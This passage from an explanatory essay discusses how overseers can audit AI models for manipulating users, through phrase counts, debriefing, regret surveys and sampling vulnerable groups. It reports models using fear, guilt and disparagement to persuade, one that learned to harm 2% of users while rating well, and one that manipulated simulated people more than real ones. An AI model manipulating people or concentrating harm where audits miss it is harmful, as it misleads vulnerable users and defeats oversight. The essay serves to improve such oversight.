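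People exposed to appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those who heard it disparage other groups or cast doubt on their surroundings were more likely to. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone. But if they reflect the tactics' effects, a developer who penalized every manipulative phrase equally might mostly remove appeals that didn't work. The number of manipulative phrases could then fall by two-thirds while the model remained just as persuasive.

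The count is still useful. The DeepMind researchers regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, even if it fails. And if a model persuades people just as well without manipulative tactics, some of its remaining influence may come from honest argument. An auditor who wants to know how much the model influences people has to measure that separately.

### Asking users directly

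Debriefing means telling a random sample of users what the system was doing and seeing whether they change their minds. It makes users aware of influence they hadn't noticed. In the book experiments, debriefing led some people to give up a book they had just chosen to keep. A company could also ask users before debriefing them whether they had noticed anything, and use the answers to estimate how many misled users each complaint represents.

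The DISARM experiment found that debriefing can damage trust, including trust in other companies' products. Some people will defend a choice because they made it, and others can't undo theirs. An overseer can't explain a tactic that nobody has identified. Showing users a neutral reply next to the one they received could partly solve that last problem, since participants in Shi and colleagues' interviews sometimes recognized a problem only when they saw the alternative. But the neutral reply has to come from a model without the same fault.

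An overseer can also wait a few weeks and ask a random sample of users whether they regret anything they did on the system's advice. People who would never file a complaint may still answer a short survey. This works best for outcomes that become visible with time, such as a bad purchase or a damaged friendship, and poorly for false beliefs, because people who still hold them see nothing to regret. Users who left in disgust may ignore the survey, and a company would need a comparison group to know how much regret is normal. The answers may also arrive after the company has replaced the model.

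### Looking at the people most at risk

Any of these checks can fail if the overseer looks only at averages. In the simulated-ratings experiment, a model learned to harm 2% of its users while treating the rest well. A debriefing of 1,000 random users would include about 20 from a group that size, too few for a reliable estimate.

Overseers could instead sample more heavily from groups they think are vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues found that users who were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude or dependent on it were more likely to have potentially disempowering conversations. Where users live may matter too. In the DeepMind study, participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a product that passed a test in Britain might still fail in India.

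Testers who can't safely recruit vulnerable people could simulate them, as Williams and colleagues did. But the DeepMind researchers found that their model used more manipulative tactics with simulated people than with real ones, so testers who rely on simulations may misjudge how often a problem occurs. They can also simulate only the kinds of vulnerability they think of. Finding real vulnerable people means collecting information about who is lonely, ill or easily persuaded, and a company that has this information for safety tests could also train its model on it.
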